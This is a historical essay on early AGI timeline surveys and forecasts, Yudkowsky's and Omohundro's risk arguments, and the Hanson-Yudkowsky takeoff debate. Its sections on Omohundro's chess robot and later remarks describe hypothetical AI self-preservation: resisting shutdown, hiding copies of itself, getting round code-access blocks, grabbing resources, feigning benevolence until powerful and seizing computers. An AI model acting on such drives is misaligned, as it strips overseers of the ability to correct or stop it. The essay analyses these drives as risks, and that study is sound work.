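People who work on AGI are likely to be optimistic about it, because those who expect quick success are more likely to join the field and because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers also spend more time on the problem than anyone else, so their answers may be both better informed and more biased than other people's.

Of the 21 people in the AGI-09 survey, 17 were actively doing AI research. Eleven worked or studied at universities, including six PhD students. Most of the others worked for research organisations or companies, and one was a patent attorney. They were a reasonable sample of people who attend AGI conferences, but people who think AGI is centuries away have little reason to attend one.

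Baum and the Goertzels also asked how the dates would change if the field received another $100 billion (a typo reduced the sum to $1 billion for some respondents). Most dates moved by only a few years. Respondents may have thought the field needed ideas more than money, or that existing projects were on the right track. Either way, they seem to have considered money less important than Yudkowsky did in 2001.

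The surveys by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller allow the best comparison between groups, because all four groups answered the same question. AGI conference attendees and leading AI researchers both gave a median of 2040 for an even chance. On its face, this suggests that AGI enthusiasts were no more optimistic than the rest of the field.

Low response rates weaken that conclusion. About 65 per cent of the people contacted at the AGI conferences answered, but only 29 of the 100 leading researchers and one in ten members of the Greek association did. The median answer among the 29 leading researchers was 2040, so about 15 of them named that year or an earlier one. If the 71 who did not answer all expected a later date, only 15 per cent of the leading researchers expected even odds by 2040. That is an extreme case, but even a moderate tendency for sceptics to ignore the survey would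 have shifted the median.

AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* gives little information about the 888 people who answered futurist Bruce Klein's online question, beyond calling them his "friends". The large sample makes chance less important than in the survey at AGI-09, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative circle of acquaintances.

Anders Sandberg, by then at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, acknowledged this problem. Writing as Anders3 (2011) in *When will we get our robot overlords?*, he called the institute's 2011 survey a small study of a self-selected group that proved nothing in particular. He noted that its results fitted those of Klein and AGI-09, and suggested that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model". If he was right, the agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it looks,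 because people who have read the same books and heard the same talks can make the same mistakes.

Philosophers, AI researchers and other academics in the 2011 survey gave similar answers, but with only 35 respondents the survey could have detected only a large difference between the groups. Many respondents gave substantial probabilities to both very good and very bad outcomes. Their median estimate of the chance that IBM's Watson would win its coming match on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* was 64.5 per cent. Watson won a few weeks later, which counts slightly in the respondents' favour but is almost no evidence of their ability to forecast events decades away.

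People surveyed in this period also thought human-level AI was somewhat fewer years away than an older generation had. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 people working in AI and computing when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Their median answer was 50 years, compared with 31 years at AGI-09 and 39 in the 2011 survey. Michie's respondents don't seem to have been wildly optimistic, despite the reputation of AI researchers of the early 1970s.

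### How many transhumanists expected a Singularity

The sociologist James Hughes ran the World Transhumanist Association's member surveys. In the 2007 survey, almost a third of respondents expected abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2040. Reynolds (2008), a critic of the movement, was surprised by this result in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*. He took "cataclysmic" to mean that these respondents expected the technologies they promoted to do great harm.

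The statement doesn't specify whether the change would be bad, so some members may have agreed because they expected a disaster, and others because they expected an enormous but welcome upheaval. It also doesn't mention AI. A member who expected nanotechnology to transform the world in 2035 would have agreed, while one who expected superintelligence in 2060 would not. The figure is therefore only a rough measure of how many members expected the Singularity soon.

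The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Hughes and Bostrom had founded, reused the wording in a later survey, changing 2040 to 2050. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) reported that almost half the respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent. A quarter supported transhumanism alone, and about a third supported neither. Among the transhumanists, one in three was hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism.

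Only 52 per cent of singularitarianism's supporters expected abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31 per cent of other respondents. These figures imply that roughly 40 per cent of all respondents expected it. That is more than the third who expected such a change by 2040 in the earlier survey, but it isn't evidence that expectations had risen, because the later question allowed another ten years and went to a different group. Hughes concluded that it was unclear what supporters meant by the Singularity. He thought people overestimated the chance of a hard takeoff and that a gradual build-up of social effects was far more likely.

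The most enthusiastic result came from an online poll in July 2012, paid for by the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reported that 56.5 per cent of respondents expected accelerating progress followed by a Singularity, while 25.8 per cent expected slow progress. But the question covered the next 50 to 100 years, so someone who expected a Singularity in 2100 could choose the Singularity option. Another 13.3 per cent chose expansion through the solar system, and some of them may also have expected a Singularity.

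Pellissier found many of his respondents through two well-known transhumanists, who told thousands of social media followers about the poll. He also asked the editor Amara Angelica to link to it, but she declined over concerns about privacy and the poll's methods. People who follow a prominent transhumanist and are willing to answer 49 questions are probably keener on the Singularity than the average member of a transhumanist association.

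An earlier IEET poll seemed to point the other way, but its results were misread. Treder (2009), in *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, was pleased to find that only 6 per cent of readers thought a Singularity "certain to occur before the middle of this century". He published a correction after a reader pointed out that he had misunderstood the software. People could agree with several statements, and the percentages were shares of all choices, not of voters. If 100 people each chose five statements, 6 per cent of the 500 choices would be 30 people, or 30 per cent of voters. The word "certain" would also have deterred anyone who thought a Singularity only very likely.

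Despite their faults, these surveys suggest that many transhumanists expected superhuman AI within a few decades, but that a large part of the movement was unconvinced or interested in other things. Bostrom had already observed this in his history.

### Forecasts by people building AI

Among individual forecasters, those trying to build AGI usually gave the earliest dates. In a 2007 talk, Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who was developing a general AI system, predicted human-level AI in less than ten years and probably less than five. According to AI Impacts' summary, he believed that other researchers were taking unnecessarily difficult routes and that shortcuts probably existed. Even if he was right about the other researchers, that doesn't show how long a better route would take. To predict five years, Voss needed confidence in a particular shortcut, and people are badly placed to judge shortcuts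 they have found themselves.

In a 2009 blog post, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind a year later, predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2028, one year before Kurzweil's date of 2029. He based his forecast on recent progress in neuroscience and AI and on the work that remained, as well as on hardware.

Legg's date was an expected value, the average of the possible dates weighted by their probabilities. A small chance that AI will take a century raises this average a good deal but hardly changes the date at which the odds are even. If Legg allowed for such long delays, he probably put even odds somewhat earlier than 2028. He still agreed with the forecast in 2012, so his expected wait had fallen from 19 years to 16. Under Platt's law, it would have been about 30 years both times.

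In 2009, Moravec predicted in *The Rise of the Robots* that AI would rival human intelligence "well before 2050", a less specific forecast than those he had made in the 1990s. He again argued from hardware and the brain's computing power, comparing the computers of the day with animals whose brains seemed about equally powerful. Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of general intelligence, assumed in 2012 that human-level AI would arrive not much later than the 2030s. He also reasoned from hardware and believed that software would not lag far behind.

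### Forecasts by people worried about AI

In a March 2008 postscript to his paper, Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent. He wrote that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately when he outlined a case for it, and had not meant to deny that someone could also make a case against it. He thought it was very uncertain whether and when superintelligence would arrive, and that people should take seriously the possibility that it would arrive by 2033. He noticed slightly more interest in AGI research than a few years before, but no major breakthrough.

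In the postscript, Bostrom corrects readers who had taken the paper as a prediction, but he doesn't give a date. His estimate is consistent with a chance of 5 per cent or 45 per cent by 2033. It also doesn't show that he was more sceptical than the people building AI. At least half of the AGI-09 respondents gave 2040 or later as the date by which a machine would have an even chance of passing a Turing test, so they would presumably also have given superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance by 2033.

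Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), argued in 2013 that nobody could predict the date with much confidence. He considered surveys unreliable and hardware trends insufficient without software, and he thought software progress might come in jumps. His argument supports a wide range of dates rather than a late one, since a jump could come the next year or much later.

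Also in 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen tried to put this kind of ignorance into numbers. They used a Pareto distribution to estimate how long it would be before people saw a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent. The main input is how long the field has already existed, which was about 60 years. In the simplest version, the chance that the total wait will exceed *t* years is:

P(wait longer than *t*) = 60/*t*, for any *t* of at least 60

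The chance falls to one half when *t* is 120, in about 2073. That matches the median that AI Impacts reports from their work, though the exact figure depends on the distribution they chose. The same formula gives a 10 per cent chance of a clear sign by about 2020, but doesn't reach 90 per cent until about 2553. The range is wide because the formula leaves out everything anyone knew about AI except its age. A forecaster who thought that faster computers or larger budgets mattered had good reason to reject it. But it shows how someone could see a real possibility of AI in the near future and still have a median sixty years away.

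### Did the people worried about AI expect it later?

The forecasts broadly suggest that AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than other people interested in the subject. Voss, Legg and Hutter expected it by the 2030s or soon after, and the median forecast among AGI-09 respondents was 2040. The median at the Future of Humanity Institute's conference was 2050, and LessWrong's readers gave later dates still.

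The size of the gap is hard to judge, partly because the groups were forecasting different things. The Institute's respondents were asked about human-level intelligence, LessWrong's readers about the Singularity, and the AGI-09 respondents about a machine that could hold a conversation. The same person could consistently answer 2040 for the conversation and 2060 for the Singularity. The groups also overlapped, since the Institute's conference attracted people who worked in AI, and Legg worried about the dangers of the machines he wanted to build. Most LessWrong readers were not researchers, although many had read a lot of Yudkowsky's writing about the risks. In 2011, a quarter of their answers put the Singularity in 2050 or earlier, and a quarter put it in 2150 or later.

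The safer conclusion is that the people worried about AI, as a group, did not expect it earlier than the people building it. Expecting AI soon would be an obvious explanation for their concern, and it was part of the explanation for Yudkowsky's in 2000. But by 2011 most of his readers didn't share that urgency about dates.

The LessWrong figures also fit poorly with the common suspicion, sometimes called the Maes-Garreau law, that futurists predict wonderful technologies will arrive just in time to save their own lives. The median respondent in 2011 was 25 years old and would turn 94 in 2080. Some readers may have expected to live longer than usual, as many transhumanists hoped to. But a reader who wanted a comforting date could easily have chosen one several decades earlier, such as Kurzweil's 2045.

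## The AI safety arguments of 2006 to 2010 and what they assumed about timing

Between 2006 and 2010, the people worried about AI argued that it could be dangerous whatever its goal, and that it might become powerful before anyone could correct it. Neither argument depends on when AI arrives, so both gave them a reason to start safety work even if they did not expect AI especially soon. The second argument depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in the last weeks of 2008.

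### Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*

In August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) finished drafting a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have cited the major works on the subject but knew of none.

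Much of the chapter is about mistakes people make when they predict what an AI will do. One mistake is to infer what a machine will do from what it could do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it will do so only if its goals lead it to. Yudkowsky found the same mistake in arguments that AI will wipe people out and in arguments that it will cure their diseases. He thought the range of possible minds was so wide that no such prediction could hold for all of them. He saw the task as choosing one powerful design that people had good reason to expect would have beneficial effects.

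People could fail at this by building the wrong thing, which Yudkowsky called philosophical failure. For example, programmers might order an AI to establish communism because they believe it will make people happier. If they are mistaken, an AI with a fixed instruction can't reconsider it when better information becomes available.

Programmers could also fail because their program doesn't do what they think it does. In 2001, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed teaching machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then making human happiness, as they had learned to recognise it, their basic goal. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might behave well as long as being helpful was its only way to produce smiles, but might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces once it was powerful enough. Hibbard replied that the problem did not apply to reinforcement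 learning in general.

If Yudkowsky was right, programmers could test this machine for years and see nothing wrong. Extra time before the takeoff would help them only if they spent it understanding the design, because they could learn very little from the machine's good behaviour.

Yudkowsky expected the takeoff itself to be sudden, and compared it to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor. Physicists in Chicago built that reactor in 1942 by slowly adding layers of graphite and uranium, but it could not sustain a reaction until the fifty-seventh layer. He argued that the slow pace of AI research likewise did not indicate what would happen once an AI crossed the threshold. He used the reactor example again in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, one of his posts in the debate with Hanson.

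The comparison is better evidence that self-improvement has a threshold than that it would be fast above that threshold. He gave a figure of 1.0006 further fissions per fission for a pile just above the threshold. At that rate, the reaction takes about 1,150 rounds to double, which is very little time because each round lasts a small fraction of a second. An AI that improved at the same rate, with each round taking a day, would need more than three years to double its ability.

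Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, but humans went from caves to skyscrapers and chimpanzees did not. He inferred that a modest improvement in a mind's design can have enormous effects. He also thought people would misjudge an AI's progress because they see a huge gap between a village idiot and Einstein. On a scale that includes mice, the two are almost in the same place, so an AI might seem stupid until shortly before it became brilliant.

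A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human one would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. Yudkowsky sketched a way for such a mind to obtain nanotechnology in about a week by ordering custom proteins from laboratories. He called the scenario imaginary and supposed that a faster mind would find something better. At that speed, waiting three days for a delivery would feel like more than 8,000 years, so physical steps would take up nearly all of the week. How long a takeoff lasts therefore depends a good deal on how much the AI could work out without experiments, which nobody knew.

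The chapter does not predict when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky declined to give a narrow range for how fast an AI's intelligence would grow, and wrote that people could not rely on much warning before someone built one. He thought cheaper computers would bring AI closer by letting researchers succeed with less understanding, and joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. He counted Moore's law as bad news because cheaper computers would do nothing to make an AI friendly.

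The speed of takeoff mattered more to Yudkowsky because it determined what kind of plan could work. If AIs improve slowly and no single one can do global damage, it is enough for most developers to be careful, which laws can encourage. If the first AI past some threshold quickly becomes more powerful than everything else, the outcome depends on that one machine, and a single well-funded group could in principle settle it. In the worst case, any careless project could cause a catastrophe, however many careful ones came before it, and Yudkowsky saw no hope there because everyone would have to cooperate. He planned for the case in which one AI quickly overtakes everything else. He thought that technical work for a sudden takeoff would still be useful in a slow one, but that a plan that assumed slow growth could fail completely in a fast one.

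### Omohundro's chess robot

Yudkowsky had warned against predicting what all AIs would want, but Steve Omohundro, of the company Self-Aware Systems, made such a prediction in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals were harmless. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers deliberately counteract them.

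He gave a ten-minute version in March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. In the transcript, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. His example is a robot that wants to play chess. The argument runs as follows:

1. Better algorithms would improve the robot's play for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
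2. A careless change could alter its goals and spoil everything it does afterwards, so it first needs to know exactly what its goals are.
3. The clearest way to state them is as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number.
4. A robot with a different utility function would pursue something else, so the robot protects the one it has.
5. A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess, so it resists being switched off.
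6. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal, so it tries to get more of them, and it has no particular reason to care who loses them.

The result, he said, would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro based the third step on a theorem from economics. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You could drive in circles forever, paying for fuel without ending up better off by your own standards. The theorem shows that an agent avoids traps like this if it acts as though it were maximising expected utility, the same kind of sum Yudkowsky used to compare actions in his 2000 plan.

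Evolution and markets remove only the inconsistencies that a rival is already exploiting. Omohundro thought a self-improving AI would look for all of its inconsistencies before a rival could exploit them, and fix any that didn't take too many resources.

The theorem doesn't establish the fifth and sixth steps, because an agent can maximise expected utility and assign the highest number to being switched off. Those steps depend on what the goal is and how far into the future it reaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot expects to play ten games a day for ten more years, or 36,500 games. It could spend one day hiding a copy of itself to reduce the chance of an immediate and permanent shutdown by one percentage point. It would lose ten games that day but gain 365 on average. A robot that cares only about today's games would be giving up ten games for nothing.

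Omohundro listed three exceptions to his claim that AI systems would protect their utility functions. In the one he credited to Carl Shulman, an AI facing an enemy might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show the enemy that it had done so, because a believable threat can prevent an attack.

He doubted that barriers would hold, because a system that would benefit from changing its own code has a reason to get around a block on access to it, perhaps by building another program to do what the block prevents. He recommended carefully designing the system's goals instead, and including human values in them.

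*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only among the chess positions it searches. More computing power would let the program search more positions, but it still couldn't consider protecting its power supply, because that isn't a chess move. The objection is correct about programs like Deep Blue, but it doesn't apply to a machine that models the world outside the board and can act in it, a reply the same page raises. Omohundro had such a machine in mind, but his chess example made the argument look weaker than it is.

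Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems tend towards ethical behaviour, which would make highly capable ones less of a threat. Yudkowsky had held a similar view in 1997. Cooperation is often beneficial, but mainly when the other party has something to offer or can retaliate, and a much more powerful AI might not need what humans offer or fear their retaliation.

Omohundro (2016) reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that people at some of his lectures had stood up and shouted at him, while his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the point about self-protection.

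The talk gives no date, and its argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, because a system no more intelligent than a person could work out that it will achieve nothing once it is switched off. The speed of takeoff does affect how dangerous the drives are, since people can probably stop such a machine if it spends years at roughly human ability. Yudkowsky and colleagues added in 2010 that the machine might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because people who saw its real goals would shut it down. People would then have longer to act in a slow takeoff but might not realize they need to.

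### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Hanson had asked in 1998 why anyone expected superhuman AI to transform the world within a few years of its arrival. In November 2008 he put the question to Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where both then wrote. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book made up mostly of their posts and guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

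On 18 November Hanson listed the points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest that it would appear in the next few decades. Its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and some people should be working on how to make it friendly. But Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly "from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful" at less than 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 per cent.

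Hanson's alternative was still fast by ordinary standards. He expected the next change in economic growth to take a few years at most and to leave the economy doubling every week to every month. An economy that doubles every month is about 4,000 times as large after a year. But he expected the growth to be spread over many companies and machines that trade with one another and copy one another's ideas, whereas Yudkowsky expected one AI to outgrow all the rest. They therefore disagreed mostly about whether a single project could get far ahead.

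Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's case when Yudkowsky was slow to do so. A machine can rewrite all of its own code, which people can't do with their brains, so it should improve faster than they do. A system that grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts, but how long this takes depends on how fast it grows. Suppose an AI starts with a millionth of the capability of the rest of the world, and the world's capability doubles every fifteen years. If the AI's capability doubles every week, it catches up in about 20 weeks, and if it doubles every year, in about 21 years. Rivals would have plenty of time to copy its methods in 21 years, but might not manage it in 20 weeks.

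### Engelbart's tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using them on one another and to keep the results secret until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. He understood very early what computers could do, and he had a skilled team working on this kind of feedback, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which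 usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" to compare Engelbart's computer mouse with a self-improving AI, because Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains. A simple calculation supports him. If a team spends a fifth of its time handling documents and the rest thinking, a tool that eliminates the document work makes the team only 25 per cent faster. An AI that improved its own thinking could speed up the thinking as well.

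That argument doesn't fully answer Hanson, who could accept that AI removes Engelbart's bottleneck and still expect the many small improvements to come from many places. He listed conditions that let one competitor get far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or early wins that make later wins easier. Leaks of information, shared standards and a need for other firms' products keep competitors close together. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival. The winners in the transitions to farming and industry had a much smaller advantage over their rivals, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more by then.

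Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list. He added one factor, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and thought this explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. He also pointed out that an AI could seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then keep other AIs out.

### Past growth and the evolution of life

Hanson based his forecast on past changes in the rate of growth. He counted perhaps four: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Growth in each new period was much faster than in the one before. He judged from the intervals between these changes that another might already be due, and would be well overdue in a century. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between one quarter and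 one half.

Four events are very few to extrapolate from, and Yudkowsky had the deeper objection that extrapolating from past cases fails when the situation is new, so you have to understand the causes. You can predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock because other people who drank it died, or because you know what the poison does to nerves and muscles. Human engineers produced Moore's law with brains that all ran at about the same speed. If minds a million times as fast replace those engineers, he argued, progress ought to speed up, though he would not say by how much or along what curve.

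Hanson answered that he wasn't relying on a loose resemblance between events. He argued that thousands of economists had spent decades testing ideas about what speeds up innovation, while nobody else had tested the theory Yudkowsky had developed.

That theory was about what Yudkowsky called optimisation, the ability to find rare good designs among a huge number of bad ones. Natural selection does this blindly. It produced brains, which do it much better but did not redesign natural selection. Similarly, scientists build on earlier science, but science has not altered their brains. An AI that rewrote its own code would be the first optimiser able to improve its whole process of optimisation.

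Some people had objected that each further gain in intelligence might take exponentially more work. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on human ancestors and had not needed exponentially more time for each step. This is evidence about the gains from apes to humans, but it's weaker evidence about gains beyond the human level, where improvements could be harder to find. The argument also assumes that people can say what counts as an equal step.

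Hanson tested the theory that changes to the process of improvement matter most by checking whether growth had jumped when they occurred. Yudkowsky had named cells, sex, writing and science as examples of such changes. Hanson counted five dramatic events in the fossil record and thought perhaps two of them fitted. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and he doubted that it had caused farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution.

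Yudkowsky said that Hanson was reading too much into his examples. Yudkowsky wanted to measure how quickly new designs replace old ones, which may not show up as growth. For example, a new kind of wolf that was 20 per cent better at hunting and used 10 per cent more energy would replace the old kind, but the number of wolves could fall. The point is fair, but it made Yudkowsky's theory very hard to check. Hanson told him that if he couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he had better have other data to connect them to.

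Yudkowsky answered that he was asking only an easy question, whether self-improvement would fall in the narrow range that allows a smooth, gradual takeoff. He thought self-improvement would either fizzle out or explode. He had made the same argument to the Extropians in 1998, when he wrote that each gain in intelligence either produces a large enough further gain to sustain the reaction or doesn't.

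*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) later identified a case between the two outcomes, in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a definite date. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, infinitely many fit into two years. If the second doubling instead takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, a hundred doublings take a little over five years and growth never becomes infinite at a definite date. According to the paper, infinite growth by a definite date requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, which makes it harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. A hundred doublings in five years would still be an explosion in practice, so this counts against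 a mathematical singularity much more than against Yudkowsky's fears.

### How the debate ended

Hanson and Yudkowsky stopped debating in December 2008 without agreeing. One of Hanson's last posts was titled "What Core Argument?" In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them, which he said went strongly against his inclinations. One was that a well-designed mind would need much less data and computing than a human. He thought it could learn first from a few programmers and later from the huge amount of material available electronically.

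A local takeoff requires an AI that is largely self-sufficient, because one that depended on the rest of the economy for knowledge, parts and experiments could not advance far beyond it. The physicist David Deutsch saw no reason to single out AI when the world already has billions of intelligent humans. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* contains the reply that digital minds are faster, can copy themselves and can coordinate their goals. Speed alone may not be enough. A single mind working a million times as fast as a person does the thinking of a million people, about one part in 7,000 of the world's total. To get ahead of everybody else, it would also need many copies, much better ideas or a very important secret.

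The two men debated again in person in 2011. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side state formally how much further intelligence it expects from a given investment of intelligence, so that each could say which versions of its view the historical record had ruled out. This partly answered Hanson's complaint.

In a much later conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said the early writings relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction. He thought Paul Christiano had made a strong case that AI would progress substantially before any takeoff driven by self-improvement. Yudkowsky did not remember changing his mind because of Christiano, but said events such as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, had shifted his views a lot.

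### Brain emulation as a separate route

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what kind of machine would come first. Hanson expected whole brain emulation. Based on trends he thought reasonable, he estimated that it was two to six decades away, between 2028 and 2068. He accepted the view of most older AI researchers that hand-coded AI would take many decades.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2008) made emulation easier to discuss by treating it as an engineering project. Researchers would have to scan a brain in enough detail, turn the scan into a model and run the model on a powerful enough computer. Moravec and Kurzweil had used the brain mainly to estimate how much computing AI would need, and Bostrom had hoped in 1998 to copy its general principles. An emulation instead copies a particular brain, so its makers might succeed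 without understanding how intelligence works.

This affects forecasts because people can measure progress in scanners and computers, but not how close they are to a missing insight. It also affects the takeoff, because once one emulation works, its owners can run as many copies as they have computers for. A long period of visible progress could therefore still end in a sudden change. Hanson and Shulman both wrote posts on this during the debate.

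Yudkowsky had argued in his chapter that emulation would not come first. He reasoned that by the time researchers could scan a brain in such detail, they would already have enormous computing power and detailed pictures of the brain at work, which they could use to build an AI. He compared upgrading a scanned human to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which he thought would be harder than building the aircraft from scratch. The comparison applies better to improving an emulation than to making one. A faithful copy of a good engineer would be useful without any upgrade, especially if it could run quickly and in large numbers.

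By 2010 the Singularity Institute was taking emulation more seriously. Yudkowsky and colleagues cited the roadmap and suggested that safe AI might start with emulations of people whose motives were known. They also wanted research on how to prevent dangerous evolution among the copies. If emulations compete and those that copy themselves most come to dominate, the original person's good character may not last.

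### From single dates to probability distributions

A single predicted date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes, because there are several routes to superhuman intelligence and several obstacles on each. In July 2009 Stephen Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and three colleagues presented *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* at a conference near Barcelona. They wanted futurists to replace storytelling with, in the words of their subtitle, "heavy-tailed, high-dimensional probability distributions". A heavy-tailed distribution leaves a real chance of dates far from the middle, and a high-dimensional one covers many uncertain quantities at once, such as progress in hardware and neuroscience.

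The Singularity Institute applied the idea on a website called The Uncertain Future. Visitors entered their own estimates for separate questions, and the site combined them into a probability of AI arriving for each year. Visitors could therefore get a forecast even if they had never thought about the overall date.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose you think that by 2050 there is a 60 per cent chance of good enough scanners, a 70 per cent chance that researchers can turn scans into models, and a 90 per cent chance of good enough computers. If the three are independent, the chance of emulation by 2050 is:

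0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.38

If you also see a 20 per cent chance of hand-coded AI by then, and again treat the routes as independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.38) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.50

Neither route looks likely alone, but the odds that at least one succeeds are about even. Repeating the calculation for other years gives a curve of these odds over time. Vinge made the same point informally in 1993, when he cited having four routes as a reason for confidence.

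The result depends on the accuracy of the input estimates and relies heavily on the assumption of independence. A long depression, for example, would delay scanners, models and computers together. Depending on how closely the three are linked, the chance of emulation in this example could be from 20 to 60 per cent. Two people can use the method to find out which of their assumptions makes them disagree, and someone who thinks AI will probably take a century can use it to avoid treating the next twenty years as safe, but it can't determine when AI will arrive.

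### Why uncertain dates can be a reason to start

Yudkowsky and colleagues used this kind of uncertainty to justify the Institute's work. They wrote that nobody knew how to build a human-level AI, so nobody could confidently predict that it would arrive in the next few decades or rule it out. AI researchers had often underestimated the problem, most famously in their plans for the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, but they now had better algorithms, faster computers, enormous datasets and more money. Because the stakes were so high, the Institute's staff thought they should allow for the possibility of human-level AI in the medium term.

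The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of superhuman AI within 20 years, spread evenly at half a percentage point a year, and that the yearly chance stays the same after that. Suppose also that the necessary safety work takes 15 years.

| Work starts | Work is finished | Chance that AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | In 15 years | 7.5 per cent |
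| In 5 years | In 20 years | 10 per cent |
| In 10 years | In 25 years | 12.5 per cent |
| In 20 years | In 35 years | 17.5 per cent |

In this example AI probably won't arrive for more than 20 years, but a ten-year delay still adds five percentage points to the chance of being unprepared. If finished safety work would reduce the risk of extinction from 50 to 40 per cent, the delay adds half a percentage point to the total risk. With about seven billion people alive, that is 35 million expected deaths. A LessWrong reader who shared the 2011 median estimate of 2080 could accept all of these numbers.

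If safety work takes 15 years, waiting for a clear sign that AI is close does no harm as long as the sign comes at least 15 years ahead. If it comes only five years ahead, the work will be finished ten years late, whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2130. The case for starting early therefore depends on how long the warning is compared with the work, and hardly at all on the most likely date of AI's arrival.

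The amount of warning depends on the speed of takeoff. If AIs spend decades near human level, everyone will see them and have time to respond, but if one AI can go from unimpressive to overwhelming in weeks, there may be no useful warning. Yudkowsky and colleagues also pointed out that cheap hardware may have accumulated by the time someone writes the software, so AI that arrives later could come with less warning.

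Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also kept the two questions separate, writing that people may create human-level AI this century and that an intelligence explosion may follow shortly afterwards. The Institute's successor, MIRI, has since become much less cautious about dates. *The Problem* states that MIRI's staff would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

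### Objections to starting early

Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that as advanced AI gets closer, "it will be easier to learn how to reduce risks effectively", which may be the best reason to wait. In the example above, suppose that researchers ten years from now could work three times as fast because they will know what AI looks like. They would need five years and would finish in year 15, the same year as a team that started today. Waiting would not delay the result, and the money could be used for something else in the meantime.

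The Institute replied that people should choose early work whose benefits grow over time, such as founding a research field, training people and studying how to avoid an arms race. This is a good reply, since researchers in ten years will work faster partly because of what others did before them. But it is a better argument for a small field that prepares for later work than for an immediate attempt to solve the whole problem.

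Hanson's scepticism about a local takeoff suggests another objection. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, people can correct mistakes as they appear, and laws and competition will help. Yudkowsky answered that preparing for a sudden takeoff does no harm if the takeoff turns out to be slow. That ignores what else the same people could have done with their time. Someone who puts the chance of a sudden takeoff at 1 per cent should value work that helps only in that case a tenth as much as someone who puts it at 10 per cent. Hanson still agreed that some people should prepare for a sudden takeoff. So few people were then working on the problem that the difference between the two estimates had little practical effect.

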